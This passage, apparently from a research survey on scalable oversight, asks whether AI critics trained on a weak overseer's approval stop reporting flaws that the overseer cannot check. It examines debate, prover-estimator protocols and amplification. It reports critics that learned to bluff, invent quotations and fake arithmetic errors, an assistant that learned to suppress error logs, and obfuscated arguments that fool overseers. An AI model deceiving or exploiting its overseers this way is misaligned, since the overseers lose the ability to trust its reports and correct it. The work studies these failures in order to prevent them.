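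So far the critic has only filtered a fixed set of answers. If developers also train the answer model to satisfy the critic and the overseer, the mix of answers will change. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its chance of acceptance. Sound answers and answers with uncheckable flaws always pass, while answers with checkable flaws pass one time in ten. After two rounds, answers with checkable flaws have almost disappeared, but nearly 15% of answers are still flawed. More training barely helps, because there will always be ten answers with uncheckable flaws for every 60 sound ones, so the flawed share cannot fall below 14%.

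Flawed answers sometimes look better than sound ones, and more training then makes them more common. If sound answers pass only nine times in ten, because honest warnings or untidy details sometimes count against them, while answers with uncheckable flaws always pass, the share of flawed answers grows every round. Starting from ten flawed answers for every 60 sound ones, the two kinds become equally common after about 17 rounds. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but small, consistent differences in reward add up in them too.

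Lang and colleagues describe a software assistant that can make a flawed answer look better by hiding errors. When an installation fails, the log contains an error message unless the assistant suppresses it, and a person who is not suspicious enough will prefer the log without one. In simulations, the assistant learned to suppress the messages when trained under those conditions.

They also prove a more general result for settings in which what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose the best behaviour is not the one that looks best to the evaluator. A model that learns the best-looking behaviour must then do at least one of two things. It may make the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice some real quality to make its work look as good as it is, which they call overjustification. They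 compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An answer model under pressure from a critic could waste effort in the same way, for instance by adding tests that impress the overseer but make the program no safer.

Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in automated safety research. Training on human approval would concentrate the remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch, and could make mistakes harder to spot over time. They argue for this prediction but do not measure the effect.

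*RLVP* (2026) describes a critic that performed badly when its own judgement became the reward, which made it the overseer as well. The critic, a copy of the answer model, noticed obvious rule violations but almost never noticed when the model had overwritten a file without reading it first, even when given the rule. Larger critics did no better on such rules. On another task, the critic was fairly good at detecting hidden failures in finished work but useless as a training reward. An ordinary program could have checked the rule about overwriting files, so a better overseer was easy to build.

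Retraining the critic as the answer model improves should help with the three checkable flaws that slipped through, because the overseer can confirm them and reward the critic for reporting them. But the overseer's verdicts on the ten uncheckable flaws stay the same in each round of training, so the critic gains no more reason to report them.

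## What experiments show about flaws that critics know and do not report

If the argument is right, the internal computation of a critic trained on a weak overseer's verdicts should still separate fragile patches from sturdy ones, but its critiques should not. To check for this, researchers have to measure both which flaws a model can detect in an answer and which ones appear in its critiques.

### Measuring unreported knowledge

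Saunders and colleagues devised a way to compare these abilities by measuring how much each one helps in choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One network wrote the answers, predicted whether people would find fault with them and wrote the critiques, so they expected any mistake it "knew about" in one task to be available to it in the others.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of a story, and one of them gets the ending wrong. The generation score, *G*, is the average quality of the model's summaries when nobody chooses between them. For the discrimination score, *D*, the discriminator estimates how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the lower estimate. *D* is the average quality of the summaries they keep. The critique score, *C*, is the same average, except that the model writes one critique of each summary, a person judges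 whether the critiques are valid and how severe the faults are, and the researchers keep the summary that looks better by those judgments. The critique-discrimination gap is *D* − *C*. When the gap is positive, the model can sometimes tell which summary is worse even though its critiques don't persuade a person.

One measure of quality is how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. On this scale *G* is 0.5 by definition, and even a perfect choice between two answers scores only 0.75, because the ordinary answer is the chosen one half the time, which counts as half a win, and the worse of the two the other half, which counts as a full win. The useful range is therefore 0.25 wide, and a gap of 0.05 would be a fifth of it.

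### The gaps of 2022

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, the logical-formula task. The gap was negative for six-digit addition, where a critique names a wrong digit, and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where a critique names a question with a wrong answer. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their discriminators also improved. The gap may have narrowed with size on most of the artificial tasks, while the trend on RACE was the opposite.

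A negative gap, in which a model seems to state flaws it cannot detect, probably results from how the researchers measured *C*. A person, or a program in the artificial tasks, checks every critique before it counts, so the model can guess. A model that doesn't know whether a sum is right can still claim that the third digit is wrong, and the checker will reject the claim if it is false. The discriminator has no checker to filter out its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to predict which of its critiques were valid, but they did not investigate further.

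The incentive argument does not explain the positive gap on logical formulas. An overseer can easily confirm that a clause fails, so it can reward every true critique. The model could apparently detect, to some degree, that an answer was wrong, but could not always find the failing clause. A gap can therefore come from a lack of skill in stating flaws, so its size alone is not enough to identify the cause.

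For summaries, the researchers also gave the model more chances to report flaws it could detect. They showed a person either eight critiques of each summary or the one critique out of eight that the model predicted would be most helpful. Both methods worked better than showing a single unselected critique, but critiques still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

A further test used pairs of summaries by the same person, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how likely a labeller was to find each critique valid and helpful. The researchers then checked whether the critique with the highest estimate was about the misleading summary. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques, but it appeared to level off below the discriminator's accuracy. The discriminator detected something about the misleading summaries that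 the critiques rated most likely to be accepted did not convey. Of the 2022 study's tests, this one comes closest to putting a critic under pressure to please an overseer, because choosing critiques by predicted acceptance is a weaker form of the pressure a reward applies.

That "something" may not have been a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator may recognise a labeller's writing style and mark the answer down because that labeller's work tends to attract complaints. This explanation is less likely in the paired test, where the same author wrote both summaries, although an attempt to mislead may also leave stylistic traces. The model may also have rated safe quibbles as more helpful than serious objections.

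The 2022 gaps are only suggestive, for two larger reasons. First, the critics learned by imitating people and were never trained on a reward, so the gaps cannot show what a reward does. Second, human judgement was the measure of quality for summaries. If a summary had a flaw that the labellers could not confirm, they would have rated it as sound, and a discriminator that flagged it would have scored lower. The measured gap for summaries therefore covers only flaws that people can confirm.

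A discriminator can also miss things that the critic catches. McAleese and colleagues, who built CriticGPT, trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows. Anyone trying to show that a critic knows about flaws it doesn't report will therefore need more than one measure of its knowledge.

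### True critiques that a weak overseer rejects

The critic's reward also depends on what the overseer does with a critique. The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues examined this closely by adding a critic to five pairings of a stronger answer model with a weaker overseer. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the answer model argues for its own answer unopposed. In the debate condition, a critic built from the same model decides whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. The overseer sees the full problem and the answer in both conditions.

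The researchers scored the overseer's verdicts by macro-F1, which penalises an overseer that approves everything. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect, the F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the overseer's verdicts for that class that are right and *R* is the share of answers in that class that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60% of answers are correct, an overseer that approves all of them is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

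The last two columns of the table give the share of the overseer's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking, as judged from transcripts.

| Answer model and critic | Overseer | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Overseer checks, no critic | Overseer checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
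| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on how the overseer's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points, mainly because the overseer's performance without a critic improved.

Critics helped in the three pairings that met two conditions. The first was that the critic judged answers better than the unaided overseer did. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its overseer, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All five models were better at judging answers than at solving the problems, so that advantage did not predict where a critic would help. The second condition was that the overseer checked the critic's claims. In the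 successful pairings, the overseer's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, which suggests that little of what the critic could tell failed to reach the overseer. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so their separate effects can't be determined from this study.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's online account of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a case from each group. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The answer model's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. The critic objected that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. A star gives this minimum, because the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes forms a subtree of size one. For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program accepted a request for 3. The overseer had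 approved the program without the critic, after working through the supplied examples. When it saw the critic's objection, it rederived the bound, traced the three-node case and changed its verdict.

In the other case, a gpt-oss answer model wrote a program that was correct for every *n* of 1 or more but failed at *n* = 0. The critic pointed this out. The overseer needed only to follow a few lines of code to confirm it. At *n* = 0 the loop never runs, so a variable keeps its initial value of 1 and the program prints 4. Instead, the overseer drew up a table of checks whose row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program did not contain. It then rejected the objection with high confidence.

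The flaw at *n* = 0 is very easy to check, yet the overseer missed it. If the overseer's verdict had set the critic's reward, the critic would have received less reward for telling the truth. A critic trained on a careless overseer's verdicts could therefore learn to leave out obvious bugs as well as obscure ones. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Elasky and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and did not train any critics. Their critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections, but the experiment cannot distinguish flaws that a critic overlooked from flaws that it noticed and left out.

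### Overseers who already believe the answer

An overseer usually reads the answer before the critique, and may already be inclined to trust the answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how this inclination affects human evaluators. It first reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The result looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by cross-examining it.

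In the transcripts, participants who answered multiple-choice questions of fact correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.52 against 5.60), and those who asked nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. A team that works this way can be more accurate than either member alone without anyone evaluating the model's arguments. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, where participants had no time to read the text and rarely knew the answer in advance.

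In a new experiment, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how confident they were, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The guided group got 73% right and the unguided group 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone got 75%, so on average participants did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

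Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer also rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though by less. They often took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Poor guidance probably contributed, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

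This result complicates the idea that more time makes a flaw easier to check. Twenty minutes of honest effort made these evaluators more confident in wrong answers, and a correct critique would have had to overcome that confidence. But the experiment had no critic arguing against the answers, and the participants were not experts. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with better protocols or easier evaluations.

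### Training against a weak overseer

None of these experiments trained a model on an overseer's verdicts. Wen and colleagues did in the 2024 study where people accepted more wrong answers after models had trained on their approval, but those models wrote answers rather than critiques.

In later work, Kenton and colleagues reproduced the effect with an AI overseer. When they trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, the skill of convincing the overseer carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that an overseer's weaknesses vary little from problem to problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. Asking the overseer to pick the better of two solutions, instead of rating one, led the answer model to exploit those weaknesses sooner. If critics learn in the same way, a modest number of uncheckable flaws in training might teach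 them what an overseer tends to reject.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics on a weak overseer's verdicts, rewarding them when the overseer rejected an answer. In one version, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but the reward trained this honesty out of it, and by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. It pointed out steps that the answer model had skipped and quibbled about the wording of the problem.

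The most suggestive observation comes from runs with a weaker overseer. The researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly work through a problem by itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the answer model had misread the question. Nearly all of its valid critiques concerned copying errors.

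This roughly matches the argument's prediction. An overseer that barely reasons can still confirm a copying error by comparing two lines, but it cannot follow an objection to a subtle inference. The remaining true critiques were of the kind this overseer could check. However, this observation comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, without counts, and the researchers did not test whether the critic still recognised the deeper errors. A length limit on critiques may also have favoured simple objections.

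In another run with the weakened overseer, the researchers told the answer model to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Training on the overseer's verdicts soon led the answer model to ignore its instruction, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. The training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, which the overseer continued to accept. Despite these false critiques, the answers became about as accurate as they did with an ordinary critic.

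Other experiments have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work with a similar design in which answers improved while the critic learned to exploit the overseer with spurious objections. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training on an overseer's verdicts made those verdicts more accurate on questions about stories, so such training evidently does not always make matters worse. But an overseer can reach accurate verdicts even when a critic leaves some flaws unreported, and these studies did not compare what their critics said with what they knew.

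A smaller experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to doing so. They kept the answer model fixed and used the correct answers to train critics under two different rewards. The first rewarded the critic for classifying each solution correctly. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on, so the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The second rewarded the critic when the weak overseer reached the correct verdict after reading the critique, and progress under this reward was slow.

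The critic in this experiment had every incentive to tell the truth but still had trouble convincing a weak overseer. Under an ordinary reward for accepted critiques, the same trouble would reduce the reward for true statements. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the overseer's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the overseer may have been too resistant to changing its verdicts, but they did not investigate the cause. They also warn against comparing the two rewards directly. A critic rewarded for convincing the overseer had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones, so the difference between the two learning curves does not measure a critique-discrimination gap.

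### What a direct test would look like

No experiment found so far tests the argument directly. Saunders and colleagues compared the flaws their critics reported with the flaws those critics knew about, but did not train the critics by reward. Kenton and colleagues did train critics on a weak overseer's verdicts, but did not measure what the critics still knew. A direct test would train critics this way and then compare what they know with what they report, separately for flaws the overseer can check and flaws it can't.

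The researchers would need many pairs of programs like the fragile and sturdy payment patches, which look alike though only one will fail. They would find out which one fails using a method the overseer doesn't have, such as simulated traffic. Knowing whether a final answer is right would not be enough. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. If the reward depended only on the final answer, a critic that correctly objected to such a step would be penalised for helping to reject a correct answer.

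The researchers would also need two overseers based on the same model, a weak one that could only read the code and a strong one that could also run the simulation. Only the strong overseer could then check a given flaw, and because the flaw is the same in both cases, any difference in reporting could not be explained by some flaws being harder for the critic to notice. Before training, the researchers would show both overseers true and false warnings in identical wording and compare how often each overseer accepts them. They would keep the flaws for which the weak overseer accepts true and false warnings equally often and the strong overseer accepts almost only true ones. They would also add some ordinary flaws that both overseers can confirm.

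Three copies of one critic would then train on the same programs. The weak overseer would reward the first copy, and the strong overseer would reward the second. The third would get its reward for making true claims, regardless of what either overseer thought of them.

After training, the researchers would measure how far each critic's warnings depend on the truth:

P(critic warns | the program is fragile) − P(critic warns | the program is sturdy).

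The difference matters more than the number of warnings, because a critic that ignores the truth might warn about every program or none, and the difference is zero either way.

A discriminator built from the trained critic would provide the same measure for knowledge. The researchers would have to repeat this measurement after training, because a reward can make a critic worse at judging answers as well as less likely to report the flaws it knows about. Xi and colleagues found that critics rewarded only through another model's revisions got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. Discriminators can also miss flaws that critics catch, so the researchers could add a second check by briefly retraining the critic with a reward for true claims. If the critic returned to giving accurate warnings much faster than an untrained copy learned to give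 them, it had probably kept the knowledge.

The following invented figures show how three possible results for the critic trained by the weak overseer would differ. Each figure is the rate for fragile programs minus the rate for sturdy ones.

| Possible result on uncheckable flaws | Discriminator flags the program | Critic warns about the program | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without reports | 0.80 | 0.05 | The critic has inherited the blind spot |
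| Knowledge with reports | 0.80 | 0.70 | An honest habit has carried over |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | The critic no longer notices the flaw |

The other two critics are controls. If the argument is right, they should keep warning about fragile programs and not about sturdy ones. If they also stopped warning about fragile programs, the likely cause would be something all three critics share, such as a length limit. The critic trained by the weak overseer should also keep reporting the ordinary flaws that its overseer can confirm.

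Researchers would need to vary the mix of flaws and the length of training. When flaws the overseer can't check are rare, staying silent about them adds little reward, so a critic might keep reporting them through a short run but stop during a longer one. A single run that found no effect would therefore prove little. The researchers should also test the reward with and without a penalty for rejected critiques.

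Kenton and colleagues already had much of the necessary setup, including a fixed weak overseer, a weakened version of it, and problems with known answers. The easiest next step would be to label each error in the solutions to those problems. Researchers could then test whether the critic trained against the weakened overseer still recognises the faulty inferences it has stopped mentioning.

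## Whether debate or a stronger overseer removes the blind spot

The argument so far treats the overseer's limits as fixed. Several proposals try to extend what the overseer can check during training, either by having models break a difficult claim into pieces it can check or by giving it more help. These methods let the overseer check some flaws that it otherwise couldn't. How many flaws they bring within reach depends largely on whether the critic can locate a flaw within an argument, which can be much harder than knowing that the argument is wrong.

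### Critics of critics

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a critique may itself contain a subtle flaw, so the overseer may need another model to criticise it, and then another to criticise that criticism. Debate is the natural end of this series. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Both models are trained to win this zero-sum game.

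"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out anything else that could be said about beaches or the weather. The hope is that a strong opponent would have raised a better objection if one existed. For the same reason, a debater has to refute only one of its opponent's points, and a debater that abandons its own answer for a new one loses.

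*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 debate-like because it already has a second layer of criticism.

### One step out of 1,024

Debate works best on a long calculation that both sides can carry out. Suppose the answer model defends its payment patch with a simulation of a busy day. Each of the simulation's 1,024 steps applies fixed rules to the result of the previous step. The answer model reports that 40 requests are waiting at the end, but the critic ran the same simulation and found 90,000. The overseer has time to work through only one step.

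In a procedure that Irving and colleagues describe, the answer model gives the state after step 512. If the critic agrees, both sides accept the same state at the start of the second half but disagree about the state at its end, so the error must be in the second half. If the critic disagrees, the error is in the first half. The answer model then gives the state at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process repeats until the dispute has shrunk from 512 steps to one. After ten halvings in total, both sides agree on the state before one step and disagree about the state after it. The overseer carries out that step and sees who is right.

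Debate lets the overseer check the flaw in Critique B, which changes the critic's incentives. Without debate, a warning received the same reward whether the patch was fragile or sturdy. With debate, a critic that reports a real failure wins, but one that invents a failure loses because it ends up disputing a correct step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which one debater writes down the output of every gate in a logical circuit and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The overseer reads very little, at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates. For 1,024 gates, that is at most 13 bits: ten to identify the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

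The payment example leaves out two difficulties. The overseer must accept that the simulation's rules describe the real service, which could itself be disputed. Customers also arrive at random, but the halving procedure works only if each step has a single correct result. A dishonest answer model could choose arrivals that look plausible at every step but are far too favourable overall. Fixing the random choices in advance would restore the guarantee in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical models could learn to debate under that rule.

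### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program, *H*. If *H* answers questions alone, it can solve the class of problems called P, those a computer can solve quickly. If a model proposes a solution and *H* only checks it, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. A critic that replies to the proposal extends the range further, and so does each additional exchange. The first debater wins a debate on question *q* if

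∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has a counter-reply, and so on, until *H* decides in the first debater's favour. If longer questions may have proportionately longer debates, the method can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impractically long.

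The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not. The debaters chose pixels by searching through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows that honest play had an advantage, but not that training would lead debaters to play honestly.

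### Errors that neither side can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters used evasive answers and ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. They could not fix a third tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find.

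Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test can show that these factors exist without revealing them. A dishonest debater can deny that they exist by picking a number *X* and making two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

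Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn that such arguments are suspicious. But they also give a general method for defending a false conclusion *F*. The dishonest debater chooses a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of the two claims is false, and a debater who can't tell whether *A* is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then split each claim in two the same way. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

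The simulation also had 1,024 steps, but the critic could calculate the midpoint, so it knew which half to dispute. Here it has to guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. So in nearly every debate, the overseer ends up examining a true claim and sides with the answer model.

Accepting the complaint that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help the overseer, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the overseer sees a complicated argument, finds nothing wrong with the steps it checks, and hears two confident models disagree about the rest. This is the same problem that the fragile and sturdy patches posed, and the overseer will either reject sound arguments by believing the complaint or accept obfuscated ones by dismissing it.

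Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. In complexity terms, debaters with realistic computing power can settle only problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. The evidence from the physics debates is less firm than the mathematics. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the hidden errors was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

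### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. The answer model, or prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, or estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The answer model then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the overseer can judge. The answer model's reward depends on the size of the error it exposed in the critic's estimate, and it loses reward if it got the direction wrong.

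When the argument has one false claim among 1,024, the critic can say that the argument as a whole certainly fails and still give each claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. The answer model doesn't know where the false claim is either. At best, it can pick a claim that is probably true and object that the critic's estimate was slightly too low. This objection will usually be right, but it earns almost no reward because the error is so small.

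A dishonest critic could treat a sound argument the same way, spreading a tiny doubt over 1,024 true claims. The method therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If a conclusion requires all 1,024 claims to hold, *ρ* is 1,024, and a doubt of 1/1,024 about each claim is enough to overturn it. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies find that it works, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so *ρ* is 4.

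Without stability, an honest critic can still defeat false arguments, but true arguments also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. With stability, an honest answer model can win against any critic. A critic that gives dishonest estimates must eventually either contradict itself or have the overseer judge its claim. The stakes rise each round so that what the answer model gains at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

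Their theorem needs several further assumptions:

- The claim breaks down into small questions that human judgement can settle, and the theorem treats that judgement as correct.
- The answer model knows the answer to every subclaim in at least one stable breakdown.
- The critic can use somewhat more computation than the answer model. The amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so each split must be small.
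- The answer model commits to a strategy first, and the critic then finds a nearly ideal response to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Under these conditions, the answer model correctly answers all but a small fraction of questions. This guarantee holds on average, so the answer to any particular question can still be wrong. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists by describing a procedure for building one, but nobody can run the procedure because each step requires the true answers. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

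The first assumption matters most for inherited blind spots. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of small question, the game rewards models for agreeing with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors as an unsolved problem.

Li and colleagues give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic first checks how sensitive the answer model's breakdown of the argument into subclaims is to errors. If the breakdown is too sensitive, the answer model loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Honesty is then the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The following calculation for an argument with 1,024 claims shows how much depends on the breakdown being stable against errors.

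| Argument for a false conclusion | Claims to check for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|
| The critic can locate the false claim | 1 |
| Nobody can locate the false claim, and all 1,024 claims must hold | 973 |
| Nobody can locate the false claims, and the conclusion needs a majority when the answer model says two thirds hold | 11 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the critic and overseer can learn whether a small claim is true only by asking for human judgements. Verifying a chain of 1,024 necessary steps then takes roughly as much work as checking every step. Debate saves work on such a chain only when the critic has some other way of finding the error, as it did with the simulation.

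### Giving the overseer helpers

Iterated amplification, which Irving and colleagues discuss as a close relative of debate, strengthens the overseer directly. A person who can't answer a question breaks it into subquestions, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person can ask the improved model harder subquestions. The overseer is a person supported by many calls to a model.

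Such an overseer might be able to check Critique B by following the arithmetic, even if it could never have predicted the failure from the code. It could ask how many payment requests arrive each second on the busiest day, how many the bank can answer, and how often the patch retries. Suppose 500 new requests arrive each second, the bank answers 400, and the patch retries each unanswered request every second until the bank responds. The first second leaves 100 requests unanswered. They join the next 500, so the bank receives 600 and leaves 200 unanswered, and the backlog keeps growing by 100 a second.

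But the overseer must be able to trust the answers. If the helper trained on the verdicts of an overseer who couldn't check its traffic estimates, those estimates may be no better than Critique B. One of the researchers explains in the discussion of *Debate update* that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument here is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. The overseer can't always tell such a set from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions. If every question splits in two at each of ten levels, the tree has 1,024 questions at the bottom.

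Amplification also relies on the person to think of useful subquestions, while in a debate the opponent does this. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to ask questions that expose inconsistencies, which would make the two methods more similar.

### Why greater intelligence may not be enough

Informed oversight requires an overseer to know whatever the model it oversees knows about the quality of the model's output. An overseer can be more intelligent than the model and still not meet this requirement. Arbital's page on the subject gives an example based on a one-way function, a calculation that is quick to perform but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse.

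Suppose the overseer wants a string *y* that comes from applying such a function, *O*, to an input that begins with 111. A weak model can choose any *x* and calculate *y* = *O*(111*x*), or it can start from an input that begins with 000. Both results look like random strings, and the weak model can distinguish them only because it chose the input. A far more intelligent overseer that receives only *y* can't, because it would have to search through the possible inputs, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ if *x* is 128 bits long.

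In this version the overseer can ask the model to reveal *x* as proof and check it with a single calculation. Arbital's second version is harder to check, because the overseer wants a string that does not come from any short input beginning with 111. An honest model that picks *y* at random cannot prove that it did so, and a dishonest one can generate *y* from such an input without disclosing it.

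A separate critic that reads only *y* has no more information than the overseer about how the answer model produced it, so a better critic doesn't solve the problem either. Solving it requires access to that process. Arbital considers letting the overseer watch the model's thought processes, but the overseer would then have to understand them. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

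### Honest equilibria and actual training

Defenders of debate argue that where a protocol's assumptions hold, honest play earns at least as much as any alternative, so training that comes close to the best possible play should produce honest models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves a result of this kind, showing that the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with a higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument, which rules out arguments too long to write.

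Training experiments give some evidence that debate helps. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce the accuracy lost when a single model trained on an AI judge's rewards. But their critics also learned to quibble and bluff, so better answers don't show that training reached the honest equilibrium.

An equilibrium is a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and training may not reach one. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both models learn to be honest and, because they no longer encounter lies, forget how to expose them. Then one model starts lying again and beats the other. Real models will also play imperfectly, and play that is only close to the equilibrium may not be honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the answer model, so that the answer model always faces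 a well-trained critic. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in the prover-estimator game and report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Longer exchanges have not always helped either. In a study of weak judges that involved no training, Elasky and colleagues found that debates with rebuttals did no better than a solution followed by one critique. But weak AI judges may be a poor guide to how people would behave. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference from a comparison that kept the debater the same and varied the judge.

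### Knowledge without an argument

Even with perfect training, debate would leave out some of what a critic knows. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data. Debate can check only the first kind. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense, and may have good reason to believe, that one approach to a problem will become messy. But the physicist may be unable to write down an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.

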